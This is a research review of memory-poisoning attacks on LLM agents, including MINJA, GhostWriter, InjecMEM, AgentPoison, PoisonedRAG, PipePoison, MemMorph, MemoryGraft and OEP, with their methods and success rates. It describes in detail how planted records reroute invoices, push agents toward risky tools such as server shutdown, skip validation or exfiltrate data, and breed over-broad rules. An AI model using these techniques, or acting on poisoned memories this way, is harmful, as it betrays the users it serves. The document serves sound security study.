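*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack by an ordinary user who can only send queries and read the answers. Earlier attacks such as AgentPoison assumed that the attacker could write records directly into the agent's memory store. The store holds past queries together with the agent's reasoning, and the agent retrieves similar ones as worked examples, no matter which user they came from.

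The attacker wants the agent to confuse one subject with another, for instance by answering questions about patient A with patient B's records. The attacker asks a normal question about patient A and adds a false remark that A's data has moved. The agent repeats the remark in its reasoning and looks up patient B, and the system saves the exchange. The attacker then asks similar questions, gradually shortening the remark. The agent keeps looking up patient B because the saved exchanges now serve as examples. Eventually the memory contains an ordinary question about patient A paired with reasoning that leads to patient B.

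A source label would not help much here, because the agent wrote the harmful reasoning itself. Nor would user feedback, because in the systems that Dong and colleagues model, the agent relies on that feedback to decide whether to keep a record, and the user is the attacker.

MINJA was tested on a shopping agent, a health-record agent and a question-answering agent, all running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of injection attempts succeeded, and the agents followed the malicious reasoning for 76.8% of victims' queries.

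In January 2026, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues re-tested the attack on health-record agents in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. They chose one pair of patients and wrote 50 versions of the false remark. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B, not far below the original results. When the memory started with six correct records, two of them about the victim patient, success fell to about 6% on GPT-4o-mini and to zero on Llama.

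The two models seem to have resisted the attack for different reasons. On GPT-4o-mini, the reported injection rate fell from 100% to about 26%, which Sunil and colleagues attribute to correct records crowding the poisoned ones out of the context. If so, their "injection rate" is closer to a retrieval rate than a write rate. On Llama, the rate stayed near 100%, but the model followed the correct examples anyway. Doubling the malicious queries from two to four made little difference, but retrieving ten records instead of three raised the attack's success rate to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama.

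Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be very hard in a real hospital system with millions of records. Their results support the narrower conclusion that protection appears to come from correct records that resemble the victim's query, and a newly admitted patient may have none. Their agent also compared queries by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, so a retriever that searches by meaning could behave differently.

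MINJA also depends on a shared store, a design that Dong and colleagues say is common in existing agent frameworks. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the more recent example of Claude Tag, an Anthropic agent for Slack that serves everyone in a channel and accumulates context about it. In such a system, one member's messages can affect the answers other members get. Wang, Yang and colleagues also tested MINJA against a store of 2,000 ordinary records that kept all text verbatim, and it succeeded for 6% to 45% of queries, depending on the kind of assistant. However, they planted only one poisoned record each time, while MINJA is designed to build up several.

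### Outsiders who can send an email

An attacker without an account can still reach the agent through its tools. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) considers an office assistant that monitors its user's inbox and calendar and adds what it processes to memory. In the paper's GhostWriter attack, the attacker only has to send an email or calendar invite saying, for example, that a colleague has a new email address. When the user later asks the agent to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker.

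Torres and colleagues wrote 16 attack scenarios and tested them on five memory systems with four models, repeating each test five times. Each agent started with memories of a simulated working week. On average, about 98% of the attacks reached the memory store. Agents that retrieved the planted record acted on it about 60% of the time.

The 98% rate reflects the memory systems more than the attack. Three of the five stored the planted content every time. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, which transform content before saving it, had lower rates. When the researchers sent a standard prompt injection from another benchmark, the agents stored it about as often, but it changed their later behaviour in at most 16.7% of cases. Getting content stored took no particular skill, but writing something the agent would retrieve and use was harder.

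OpenClaw averaged 34% on MPBench, compared with 98% in the GhostWriter tests, because its model decides what to save, while most of the systems in the GhostWriter tests save something from every message. The 98% write rate may not apply to commercial assistants, because Torres and colleagues found no long-term memory agent built for office assistance and adapted the five systems themselves.

### An attack with a single interaction

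*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits the attacker to one message. The attacker picks a topic, such as health, and an output that the agent should give whenever anyone asks about that topic. The first part of the message covers the topic broadly, so that the retriever will match the stored record to many later questions. The second part is a short string, found by automated search, that pushes the model towards the chosen output.

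The attacker needs less contact with the agent than in MINJA but more knowledge of it, because the automated search requires the parameters of the agent's underlying model. It doesn't require access to the memory system. In the tests, a string optimised for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 also worked on a fine-tuned copy of that model, but never on the 3-billion or 14-billion versions. A string optimised on two small versions together worked on the 14-billion version in 64.2% of the cases where the agent retrieved the record. An attacker might therefore be able to use public models from the same family instead of the target itself. All the models tested have public weights, so the results don't show that the attack works on closed ones.

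Tian and colleagues report no write rate because MemoryOS, the main memory system they tested, logs every exchange. On average, the poisoned record entered the context for 46.5% of later questions on the topic, and when it did, the agent gave the attacker's output 76.6% of the time. Overall, the attack succeeded on 35.6% of these questions, compared with 18.1% on another system, MemGPT. They also showed that the poisoned message could arrive through a compromised email tool, and that the record then stays in memory after someone repairs the tool.

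The optimised string works only if the memory system stores it intact. Tian and colleagues say InjecMEM mainly suits systems that store the original text, and they leave attacks on systems that heavily rewrite it to future work.

### Why selection stops crude attempts

Many memory systems extract short statements instead of storing the original text. In the sleeper memory study, a separate memory manager that worked this way lowered write rates. Wang and colleagues examined why, using three such systems: Mem0, LangMem and A-Mem.

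Some memory-poisoning attacks use a trigger, a phrase meant to retrieve the poisoned record whenever the phrase appears in a later request. Without the trigger, the record should stay unused. An attacker might simply submit the trigger next to a false claim, but this can fail in three ways when the memory writer selects what to save. The memory writer may drop the trigger as irrelevant. It may save the trigger and the claim as separate records, so a later search for the trigger finds a record without the claim. Or it may reword the trigger so that it no longer matches the later request.

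AgentPoison joins the trigger and claim in this crude way. When a system stored text verbatim, both parts always survived. In Mem0, both survived in 57% of attempts with a personal assistant, 7% with a medical one and 1% with a financial one. MINJA has a similar problem because it depends on a chain of reasoning, which the memory writer may cut short or divide into separate facts. In Mem0, MINJA's poisoned content survived in 17% of attempts with the personal and medical assistants and 53% with the financial one.

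But selection did not filter out claims for being false. For comparison, Wang and colleagues submitted the false claim alone, without a trigger, and the three systems stored it in 87% to 100% of attempts. These memory writers check whether a statement is coherent and worth remembering, and a false statement can be both. The claims submitted alone never ranked first in search for the test questions, so storing them did no harm in this experiment. An attacker does not need a trigger if the record is meant to surface during ordinary tasks on its own subject, as in the invoice example.

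### Content that survives selection

Wang and colleagues designed an attack, MemPoison, around these failures. (These results do not come from the separate July 2026 benchmark of the same name.) The attack expresses the trigger and the false claim as one connected statement, which makes the memory writer more likely to keep them together. The trigger also resembles a proper name, because models tend to copy names unchanged when they summarise. An automated search then adjusts the trigger so that requests containing it retrieve the poisoned record and other requests do not.

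The three memory systems kept both the trigger and the claim in 91% to 100% of attempts across three kinds of assistant. When a later question contained the trigger, the assistant gave the attacker's answer 77% to 95% of the time. But when the researchers put the same trigger next to the claim without connecting the two, Mem0 kept both parts in about half of attempts, and the attack never succeeded.

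The high success rates apply only to questions that contain the trigger. The attacker has to get it into the user's request, for example by hiding it in a document that the user asks the agent to summarise. In a shared system, attackers can also send the trigger themselves, but then the bad answer goes to them. The main experiments measured answers to questions rather than tool calls, and Wang and colleagues leave more complex tasks with several tools to future work.

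They also tried the attack on Hermes, where the same model answers the user and decides what to save. They typed a false medical recommendation into the chat as if it were the user's own preference, so the system had no outside source to record, and a source label would have marked the claim as a user statement. Hermes stored the claim every time with Qwen3-max, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-4o, 83% of the time with GPT-5.4, and 20% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6. The end-to-end rates for the last two models were 71% and 12%.

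Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse in an earlier test, in which separate memory software decided what to store and Claude only answered questions. The software stored the poisoned content in 92% of attempts, and Claude's answers followed it on 88% of questions containing the trigger. Wang and colleagues conclude that safety training may help a model more when it decides what to save than when it answers from records already in memory. The two tests used different memory systems, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the sleeper memory study, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored the planted content but often acted on it once it was in memory.

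## How poisoned records and documents get retrieved later

A false record in an agent's memory store can affect a later task only if the retriever selects it. One common retrieval method is to search for the records closest in meaning to the user's request.

### Ranking records by similarity

An embedding model is a neural network that turns a piece of text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The system computes one vector for each stored record and another for each new request, and scores every record m against the request q by cosine similarity:

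cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

Here q · m is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |q| and |m| are the lengths of the vectors. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. The k highest-scoring records enter the context. The score does not depend on whether a record is true or on who wrote it.

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, but three are enough for an example. Suppose the three entries stand for billing, sending messages and scheduling, and every vector has length 1, so the cosine is q · m. The store holds five records, and k is 2.

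| Record | Vector | Score for "Send the customer the March invoice" (0.6, 0.8, 0) | Score for "Email the team an invitation to Tuesday's meeting" (0, 0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned: the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a second address | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| The customer's mail server rejected an email with twelve invoices | (0.28, 0.96, 0) | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| The user bills in euros | (1, 0, 0) | 0.60 | 0 |
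| Meeting invitations should include an agenda | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| The user keeps Friday afternoons free | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.60 |

For the invoice request, the poisoned record scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 and ranks first. For the meeting request, it ranks fourth and stays out of the context. If k were 4, it would be retrieved for that request too despite the poor match, much as planted records were in the sleeper memory study. A developer can require a minimum score, but this may also exclude useful records that match weakly.

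### Letting a model choose, or loading everything

In another design, a language model reads the records, or short descriptions of them, and picks the ones that seem useful. Because it can pick none, unrelated requests brought back far fewer planted records in the sleeper memory study when a model made the choice. But the model reads the attacker's text while choosing, so a record worded to seem important for every task might sway it. Some agents, such as OpenClaw, also let the model decide whether to search at all.

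The simplest design loads the whole store at the start of every session, as Hermes does. The retrieved context c_t is then M_{t-1}, and the retrieval rate is 100% for as long as the record survives. The invoice preference would be in the context even when the user asks about a calendar, though the model might have no reason to act on it. The store must stay small enough to fit in the context window, which makes it easier for a user to read through but requires the system to keep compacting it.

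Lin and colleagues list other retrieval methods, including keyword matching and searches over a graph of linked facts. They describe ShadowMerge, an attack on graph memory in which ordinary-looking interactions add conflicting facts close to an existing entry. A search that reaches the entry is then more likely to return the false facts as well.

### Documents that stay and memories that derive from them

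Poison can also persist without the agent writing anything. Suppose an attacker changes a supplier's bank account number on a company wiki page. The retriever then fetches that page every time any employee's agent looks up the supplier. The agent's user may not have permission to edit the page, but the wiki's administrators can correct it. Later searches then return the correct number, unless they run on a saved copy or an old index, which will return the false number until the operator updates it.

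The other route begins when an agent reads the page during one task and saves the account number as a note. The email attacks that Torres and colleagues tested used this route. The wiki's administrators cannot delete the note and may not know it exists, but the agent's user or operator can delete it if the software lets them see it.

A full clean-up has to remove the page, the note the agent saved from it, and anything the agent has since built on the note. Deleting only the page leaves the note in memory, and if only the note is deleted, the agent can read the page again and save the same claim. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent repeatedly distilled new skills from its earlier work. Removing the harmful source skills recovered little of the lost performance. Removing all their descendants as well recovered more, but not all of it, and the researchers could do this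 only because they assumed perfect knowledge of which skills descended from which.

### PoisonedRAG and the two conditions

Research on poisoned corpora came before most research on poisoned agent memory. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, studied an attacker who picks a question q and a false answer r, and adds a few documents to a corpus D so that a model will give that answer. They derived two conditions that each malicious document p should meet. The retrieval condition is that p is among the top k documents for the question:

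p ∈ Top_k(q, D ∪ {p})

The generation condition is that the model gives the false answer when p is its only context:

LLM(q, {p}) = r

These correspond to the retrieval and use stages of the three-stage product, without a write stage.

A poisoned document must be retrieved and must also supply the false answer, and these two conditions can conflict. A document that only repeats the question would rank very high but would not supply the answer. Zou and colleagues built each document from two parts, one to match the question and one to state the false answer in plausible prose. Their attacker had to know the question in advance and could add documents, but could not read the corpus or query the model. In the harder version, the attacker did not know the retriever either.

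In that harder version, the researchers added five documents per question to a corpus of about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. PaLM 2, a Google model of the time, gave the attacker's answer to 97 of 100 target questions. When the documents contained only the question, the retriever found all of them, but the attack succeeded 3% of the time. When they contained only the false statement, the retriever found 48% of them and the attack succeeded 69% of the time. So a plausible false statement on the right topic often worked even when nothing was added to help the retriever find it.

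Zou and colleagues also compared documents that made false statements with documents that told the model which answer to give. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the retriever found nearly all of both kinds. The false statements succeeded for 99% of questions and the instructions for 93%, so poisoned documents did not need to contain an instruction to change answers to factual questions, at least with the models of that period.

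The attack was weaker against an agent that wrote its own search queries over several steps. Success fell from 97% to 72% on the first question set, from 99% to 58% on HotpotQA, and from 91% to 52% on a third set. The agent's queries would have differed from the wording the attacker had prepared for, but that may explain just part of the drop. When GPT-4 reworded the questions before a single search, success on the first set fell only to 87%. The agent's extra searches may also have brought in correct passages.

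An attack can work with fewer than five documents per question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one document per question and reports better results than earlier attacks.

### AgentPoison and its trigger

An attacker who cannot predict the question can try to control part of its wording instead. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) does this with a trigger, which is a set of words chosen by an automated search. The search looks for words that give all requests containing them similar vectors, far from those of ordinary requests. The attacker then stores records that contain the same trigger. As a result, the records nearest to a request with the trigger are all poisoned, while other requests are far from those records.

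Chen and colleagues tested memory poisoning on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health-record agent, running on GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama 3. Each record paired a past request with a solution, and the retriever compared new requests only with the stored requests. When a new request matched a poisoned record, the record's harmful solution was added to the context as a worked example.

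The attack's end-to-end success rate was 62.6%. The abstract reports an average success rate above 80%, which matches the retrieval rate of 81.2%, the share of test requests for which every record the agent retrieved was poisoned. The abstract also reports a poison rate below 0.1%. That holds for the driving agent, where the researchers added 20 records to about 23,000, and for the question-answering agent, where they added 4 to 10,000. For the health-record agent, they added 2 to 700, which is about 0.3%.

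The end-to-end rate is also hard to interpret. For the question-answering agent, a wrong or unhelpful answer counted as the harmful outcome, but the agent got between a third and just over half of its questions wrong even without an attack. The paper gives no end-to-end rate without an attack, so readers cannot subtract the mistakes the agent would have made anyway.

AgentPoison assumes that the attacker can write records directly into the store, knows the embedding model's parameters and can get the trigger into the victim's request. Knowing the parameters matters least, because triggers optimised for one embedding model often worked on others, including an OpenAI model that the researchers could use only through its public interface. Wang and colleagues object to the assumption of direct write access, since an attacker can usually reach an agent's memory only by talking to the agent or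 through content it reads.

### Optimising for writing, retrieval and use together

PoisonedRAG and AgentPoison both leave out the step where the memory writer rewords the planted text. Zang, Wang and colleagues measured the effect of this step in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (September 2026), running four existing attacks, including Zombie Agents and MemMorph, on four open-source memory systems. Tuning the planted text for retrieval lowered the average write rate from 59.4% to 47.3%. When the researchers put the original text straight into the store, the retriever found it for 93.1% of later requests, compared with 77.9% when the memory writer had processed it first.

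The PipePoison attack optimises the planted text for all three stages of writing, retrieval and use. The attacker runs copies of likely agent set-ups, checks which stage each draft fails at, and has a language model revise the draft to fix that failure. The attacker knows the topic of the future request but not its wording, and never queries the victim's agent. To make the text work on unfamiliar agents, the attacker tests each draft on several set-ups and gives more weight to the ones where it does worst.

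The researchers built 300 tasks from long-term memory benchmarks. Each victim's store held 1,000 harmless records, including the correct answers. The table gives averages for the matched case and ranges for victims whose components the attacker had not used during optimisation.

| Victim's agent | Write rate | Retrieval rate | End-to-end rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same set-up as the attacker's copy | 76.1% | 94.2% | 73.4% |
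| Unseen agent framework and memory system | 67–68% | 93–95% | 63–64% |
| Unseen language model and embedding model | 79–82% | 89–91% | 73–74% |
| All of these unseen | 63–69% | 86–88% | 58–64% |

Without poisoning, the agents did what the attacker wanted in 0.35% of cases. The best earlier attack in the matched comparison, the researchers' adaptation of MemMorph, reached 54.3%.

The retrieval rate is higher than the write rate because it counts any memory derived from the planted text, even if the memory writer removed the harmful part. The write rate and the end-to-end success rate are close, so when the attacker's claim survived writing, it nearly always took effect.

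In these tests, the attack's success rate hardly fell when the language model or embedding model changed, but it fell by about ten points when the agent framework and memory system changed. This fits the evidence from the write stage, where the software around the model often mattered as much as the model. Optimising the text further, to a stricter target, raised success on the matched set-up to 91% but lowered it to between 46% and 58% on unfamiliar set-ups, because the text had become too specific to the attacker's copies.

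These rates apply only if the agent reads the planted text and a request on the right topic follows. All the attacked systems were open-source. Zang and colleagues' example of an attack goal is a false budget for a family celebration. Success on goals of that kind doesn't show that the same text would change a consequential tool call.

### Dilution

Benign records can keep a poisoned record out of the context, because it enters only if fewer than k other records score higher. In the invoice example, two new notes about sending invoices to this customer, scoring 0.97 and 0.98, would push the poisoned record into third place and out of the context. Adding a hundred notes about gardening would not displace it, because they would score lower than the poisoned record.

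A simple model shows how quickly this can work. Suppose each of n benign records has the same small chance p of outranking the poison for a given request, independently of the others. Then

P(retrieved) = Σ_{j=0}^{k−1} C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^{n−j}

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j records from n. With k = 5 and p = 0.1%, the poison enters the context 99.6% of the time in a store of 1,000 records, about 82% of the time with 3,000, and about 3% with 10,000. In practice p varies widely between requests, because some topics have many records and others have none.

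Across these measurements, retrieval of poisoned text depended more on whether benign records closely matched the request than on the size of the store. Zou and colleagues repeated their attack on 21 million Wikipedia passages, about eight times as many as before, and success on the first question set fell only from 97% to 95%, because few passages could outrank documents written for the exact question. AgentPoison's trigger avoids competition by moving the request to a region of the embedding space with no benign records nearby. Chen and colleagues did find that a nearly empty store offers little protection. The health-record agent originally started with four records, and almost every attack they tried succeeded often, so they enlarged the store to 700 records to make the test harder.

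Zang and colleagues varied the number of benign records from 100 to 3,000. In the set-up with the largest effect, the retrieval rate fell from 99% to 77%. End-to-end success rates with 3,000 records were still 59% to 69%. They also tested a retriever that ranks older records lower. After 100 further sessions, the attack succeeded in 49% to 59% of cases if those sessions were on related subjects, and in 57% to 66% if they were on unrelated ones.

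Retrieving more records can help or hurt the attacker. A single poisoned record is more likely to enter the context when the agent retrieves more records. PipePoison's end-to-end rate rose from 34–39% with one retrieved record to 67–73% with five, and gained little after that. The re-test of MINJA showed a similar rise when the agent retrieved ten records instead of three. But if several poisoned documents already fill the top places, retrieving more only adds benign ones. When Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 documents instead of 5, at most a tenth of them were poisoned, and attack success on HotpotQA fell to 41–43%. It rose again when the attacker planted more documents.

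Other content can dilute planted text before retrieval, when the agent first reads it. When the tool result carrying PipePoison's text grew from one item to ten, the write rate fell from 75–83% to 52–61%, and the end-to-end rate from 71–76% to 47–52%.

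## How a recalled record changes which tool or procedure the agent chooses

After the retriever puts a poisoned record in the context, the record can change the choice between two tools by giving the agent false information about the tools or about how people normally do the task. Like the planted preference about invoices, the record may contain no command.

### Three ways to change one choice

*MemMorph* illustrates this with an agent that manages servers. With some details filled in, the case might go like this. A user reports that a website has become slow, and the agent finds that one process is using almost all of the server's memory. The agent has two legitimate tools, one that inspects the logs to find the cause and another that shuts the server down immediately. Shutting down is sometimes right, for example if the process is deleting data, but it cuts off everyone using the site,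 so the agent should normally inspect the logs first.

An attacker who wants an agent to shut down a server could plant a false record, such as one saying that the diagnostic tool tends to hang when a server is low on memory. The record doesn't need to mention the shutdown tool, because an agent that expects the diagnosis to fail will look for an alternative.

A false precedent could also change which procedure an agent chooses. An attacker might plant an account of a fault that spread to other servers while an engineer spent twenty minutes diagnosing it. Agents often use past episodes as worked examples, so an agent that recalls this account may skip or shorten diagnosis to avoid repeating the supposed mistake.

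A false rule or preference misleads the agent about what people want rather than about what will happen. If the agent recalls a false rule that the operations team shuts down affected servers before investigating, it may skip the diagnosis even though it expects the diagnosis to work.

With any of these records, the agent's reasoning can look sound to someone reading the log, because its only flaw is a false premise.

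MemMorph writes the probability that the agent chooses tool t as π(t | s, M), where s is the current situation and M is the set of retrieved records. As a made-up example of how records could add up, suppose the agent would normally shut the server down 10% of the time (odds of 1 to 9) and each false record triples those odds. One record raises the probability to 25%, two to 50% and three to 75%. A real model may not combine records this regularly, and three copies of one claim may have less effect than three records that seem to come from different sources.

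### How MemMorph builds its records

The attacker picks a type of situation in which the agent should prefer a safe tool but also has a risky one. The objective is to find the small set of planted records, P, that makes the risky tool most likely on average:

max over P of E_s [ π(t_risk | s, M_s) ]

Here E_s is the average over situations of the chosen type, and M_s is what the retriever returns in situation s from a store that includes P. The attack needs no trigger phrase because the average covers many differently worded requests.

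The attacker cannot solve this directly, so the method breaks it into steps. A language model writes 200 requests that users might plausibly make, and a program groups them by meaning. A language model then drafts records in three styles, which are facts, past incidents and policies. Each draft m goes through a local copy of the memory writer, W, and the rewritten version goes to a "shadow agent", the attacker's own stand-in for the victim. The draft's score is the average probability that the shadow agent picks the risky tool:

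U(m) = (1/N) Σ_q π_shadow(t_risk | q, {W(m)})

where the sum runs over the N sample requests q. Finally, an automated search rewords the best drafts to bring them closer in meaning to likely requests, while checking that they stay fluent and still influence the shadow agent.

The paper describes its records as free of explicit instructions. That description fits the facts and incidents better than the policies, which come close to standing instructions because they recommend the risky tool as the first response.

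### Three records among 300

For the main test, the researchers used an agent with Mem0 as its memory system. They filled its memory with 300 ordinary records from successful tasks, then wrote three poisoned records directly into it, one in each style. They took three scenarios from each of three benchmarks and generated 200 tasks per scenario. MetaTool tests whether models choose suitable tools, τ²-Bench simulates customer service, and ToolBench uses a large collection of real programming interfaces. The ten models ranged from Llama-3-8B to Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and none belongs to the current generation.

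The closest scenario in the experiments to the illustrative server case comes from τ²-Bench, where a phone customer complains that their connection keeps dropping. The agent can read the status of the line or reset the customer's network settings. A reset erases any custom configuration and may cut off the service.

| Benchmark | Example of a safe and a risky choice | Success across ten models | Average | Tasks with a planted record in context |
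|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaTool | Save notes from a meeting, or export the conversation | 70.1–85.9% | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| τ²-Bench | Check a phone line, or reset its settings | 50.5–72.4% | 59.2% | 90.5% |
| ToolBench | Check whether text messages arrived, or send a bulk message | 64.3–84.7% | 74.8% | 92.6% |

The success rate is the share of all tasks in which the agent chose the risky tool. The highest rate was 85.9%, for Claude Opus 4.1 on MetaTool. The paper reports success rates above 70% on eight of the ten models, but only six exceed 70% when each model's results are averaged across the three benchmarks.

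Dividing each average success rate by the share of tasks with a planted record in context gives a rough estimate of how often agents used the record when it was there: 83% for MetaTool, 65% for τ²-Bench and 81% for ToolBench. Success was therefore lower on τ²-Bench mainly because agents more often chose the safe tool even with the record in context. These estimates are too high if agents sometimes choose the risky tool for other reasons.

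### Risky choices without an attack

MemMorph does not report how often the agents chose the risky tool when nobody had poisoned the store. This matters because, in some of the tasks, an agent might reasonably choose the risky tool without any poisoned record. In one MetaTool scenario, a user asks for a check of a website's performance and security, and the risky tool is a security scanner. In a ToolBench scenario, a user wants to understand their health risks, and the risky tool retrieves their genetic risk profile.

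The researchers also ran four other attacks on the same tasks, including PoisonedRAG and two that edit tool descriptions. Those results can roughly substitute for a test without any attack. If even the weakest attack doesn't make the agent less likely to choose the risky tool, the rate without an attack is no higher than the lowest of the four rates. On τ²-Bench that lowest rate is between 7% and 25%, depending on the model, and MemMorph's rate is 31 to 62 percentage points higher. So the planted records probably had a large effect there, even though τ²-Bench has the lowest success rates of the three benchmarks.

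The ceiling is much less useful for some other results. On MetaTool, GPT-OSS-20B chose the risky tool in 72.6% of tasks under MemMorph and in at least 55.6% under every attack. Either all five attacks worked well on this model, or it often chose the risky tool even without an attack. The assumption behind the ceiling could also be wrong, since a clumsy instruction in a tool's description might make the agent avoid that tool.

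### One kind of evidence or three

The researchers repeated the MetaTool test with three records of a single kind, and the attack's success rate fell from 78.6% to 59.4%. When the attacker planted the records through conversation, so that the memory writer had to save them, the rate fell from 71.4% to 43.1%. The paper's explanation is that a statistic, an incident report and a policy that support the same conclusion are more convincing than three incident reports.

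That explains only part of the fall. The share of tasks with a planted record in context also dropped, from 93.8% to 81.5% in the direct test. If the agent had acted on retrieved records as often as before, this drop alone would have reduced attack success to about 68%. So roughly half of the 19-point loss came from planted records being retrieved less often, and the rest is consistent with the records being less persuasive. The paper gives one overall figure for single-kind attacks, so it doesn't show whether facts, precedents or rules work best.

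Planting records through conversation instead of writing them directly into the store reduced the attack's success rate by an average of 9.9% across four models. The attack also worked on two other memory systems, MemoryBank and MemoryOS, with success rates of 57% to 71% across the benchmarks.

### Growth of the store, and other limits

To simulate continued use, the researchers added ordinary records until the store held 2,000, of which the three planted records made up about 0.15%. The attack's success rate fell to 43.1%. Each scenario's store started with records of the agent's own successful tasks. If the added records were similar, the agent could have retrieved many of them instead of the planted ones. The missing baseline matters more at this lower rate, because ordinary errors could account for a larger share of it.

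The experiments cover only single choices. In a task with several steps, the agent might notice a mistake or a person might correct it. That would help after a wrong database query, but not after a shutdown that has already disconnected the site's users. The researchers also point out that correcting one choice leaves the record in place, so it can influence the next similar task.

The attacker in these tests knows how the memory writer works and can run a copy of it. This is realistic for open-source agents, whose prompts are public, but less so for commercial ones. The shadow agent also shares the victim's tools and the template for its standing instructions. Under these conditions, the attack still succeeded in more than half of tasks against each of three screening defences.

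### Planted successes in MemoryGraft

A false precedent can describe a success as well as a failure. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) planted made-up successes in the memory of DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent from the MetaGPT framework, running on GPT-4o. When this agent judges a task successful, it stores the request and the steps it took, and later retrieves the record as an example for similar tasks.

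Each planted record pairs an ordinary request with an unsafe method. In one, the request is about checking a data file's format, and the method is to skip the check and mark it as passed. In another, the method is to package the data and send it to an outside address. The records are labelled as validated and safe. They present a shortcut as something that worked, without instructing the agent to take shortcuts in future. Srivastava and He expect the agent to copy the shortcut because of what they call the "semantic imitation heuristic", a tendency to repeat patterns from similar tasks that went well.

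One experiment tested a store of 100 ordinary records and 10 planted ones with 12 requests for common data work. For each request, the retriever combined the three best matches by keyword with the three best by meaning. Planted records made up only 9.1% of the store but 23 of the 48 records retrieved (47.9%). On average, about two of the four examples retrieved for each request came from the attacker.

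This figure is a share of retrieved records. Srivastava and He state that the agent adopts the unsafe methods, but they don't report how often. Their attack also requires the agent to read a document and run code embedded in it, which creates the poisoned store. An attacker whose code the agent will run could do plenty of damage without changing its memory. Planting records helps such an attacker mainly because the records remain afterwards and can affect other people who use the same store.

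### How a narrow lesson becomes a general procedure

MemoryGraft's records describe methods that are unsafe in themselves. Wang, Lou and colleagues showed in *OEP* (2026) that an attacker can also use a method that is correct in an unusual case and rely on the agent to apply it too widely. In their attack, an ordinary user who cannot edit the memory store targets an agent that reflects on past tasks and writes down general lessons.

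Each case the attacker submits combines an unusual task, a method that suits it, and a disaster that supposedly follows if the agent does something else. The method must do badly on ordinary tasks, which the researchers express as

E_{t∼D} [ S(t, m) ] < ε

where t is a task drawn from the ordinary range D, S(t, m) is 1 if method m succeeds on it and 0 if not, and ε is a small number.

In one travel example, the attacker's first case describes an agent that books a flight to Miami without checking the weather, and a hurricane leaves the user stranded. In another case, an agent books a cabin in Aspen without checking, and a blizzard traps the user on the way. After reading these and similar cases, the targeted agent wrote itself a rule to check the forecast before any flight, hotel or other travel booking. When a user later needed a flight to Chicago for an indoor business meeting, the agent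 looked up the weather before booking it.

The agent produced this rule through its normal learning process. Its reflection step reads a batch of cases and prompts the model for the most important principle for avoiding similar failures. A principle has to apply to tasks the agent hasn't seen yet, so the model keeps the action but leaves out particulars such as the destination and purpose of the trip, and with them the conditions that made the action useful. Because the stored rule is general, it closely matches any travel booking, and the model treats it as a required step whenever the retriever returns it.

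The agent that manages servers could likewise read a true account of how an immediate shutdown saved a database from corruption and adopt a rule to shut down first whenever a process misbehaves. If it writes this rule into a skill file, it can follow the steps without seeing the original case again.

Wang, Lou and colleagues estimate the chance of failure on a later task x by multiplying the three-stage product by a fourth factor, 1 − S(x, m), because a rule that is wrong in general can still suit a particular task. For example, checking the forecast would have been sensible if the Chicago trip had fallen in a week of heavy snow.

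### What OEP measured

In the tool-use tests with GPT-4o, a language model judged that 85.1% of the rules the agent wrote contained the kind of harmful generalisation the attacker wanted. The attack succeeded on 71.9% of later tasks, where success meant that the agent took extra steps or made redundant tool calls, not that it did anything dangerous. With a simple agent, the average number of steps rose from 1.18 to 2.87, and accuracy fell from 98.2% to 86.8%. The success rates were 59.1% for maths questions and 52.0% for medical questions, where success meant a wrong answer that the agent would not have given without the attack.

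Most of the attack's success came from the threatened disasters. When the attacker supplied only the unusual tasks, the attack succeeded on 7.0% of tool-use tasks. Adding the solutions raised this to 17.5%, and adding the threatened consequences raised it to 71.9%. The attack thus depends less on true lessons than the idea of a locally correct method suggests, because the invented hurricane and blizzard make a mild precaution look essential.

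The attack still succeeded on 64.9% of tool-use tasks when the agent saw the raw cases without summarising them into a written rule. Summarising made more difference for medical questions, where it raised the success rate from 34.3% to 52.0%.

The set-up favoured the attack in two ways. The success rate was highest when the agent reflected on a batch containing only the attacker's cases and low when those cases made up a small part of the batch, but an agent that serves many users would usually see a mixture of cases. The reflection prompt also told the model to act as a safety analyst studying incident records, which may have encouraged it to write precautionary rules.

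Wang, Lou and colleagues argue that more capable models are more vulnerable because they follow instructions better and give more weight to warnings. On tool-use tasks, the attack succeeded 30.7% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 67% to 73% of the time with four larger models. They also tested OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, after adding a module that learns skills from experience. Its average number of steps rose from 1.31 to 3.08, but its accuracy on tool-use tasks fell only from 100% to 96.5%. These results suggest that using a better model doesn't prevent the attack, but a comparison with only one small model is too little evidence for a general trend.

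The same study helps fill the gap in MemoryGraft with a re-test on maths word problems, in which the planted experiences caused errors on 52.6% of questions. This shows that agents sometimes copy planted examples, though the result concerns arithmetic rather than the choice of a tool.

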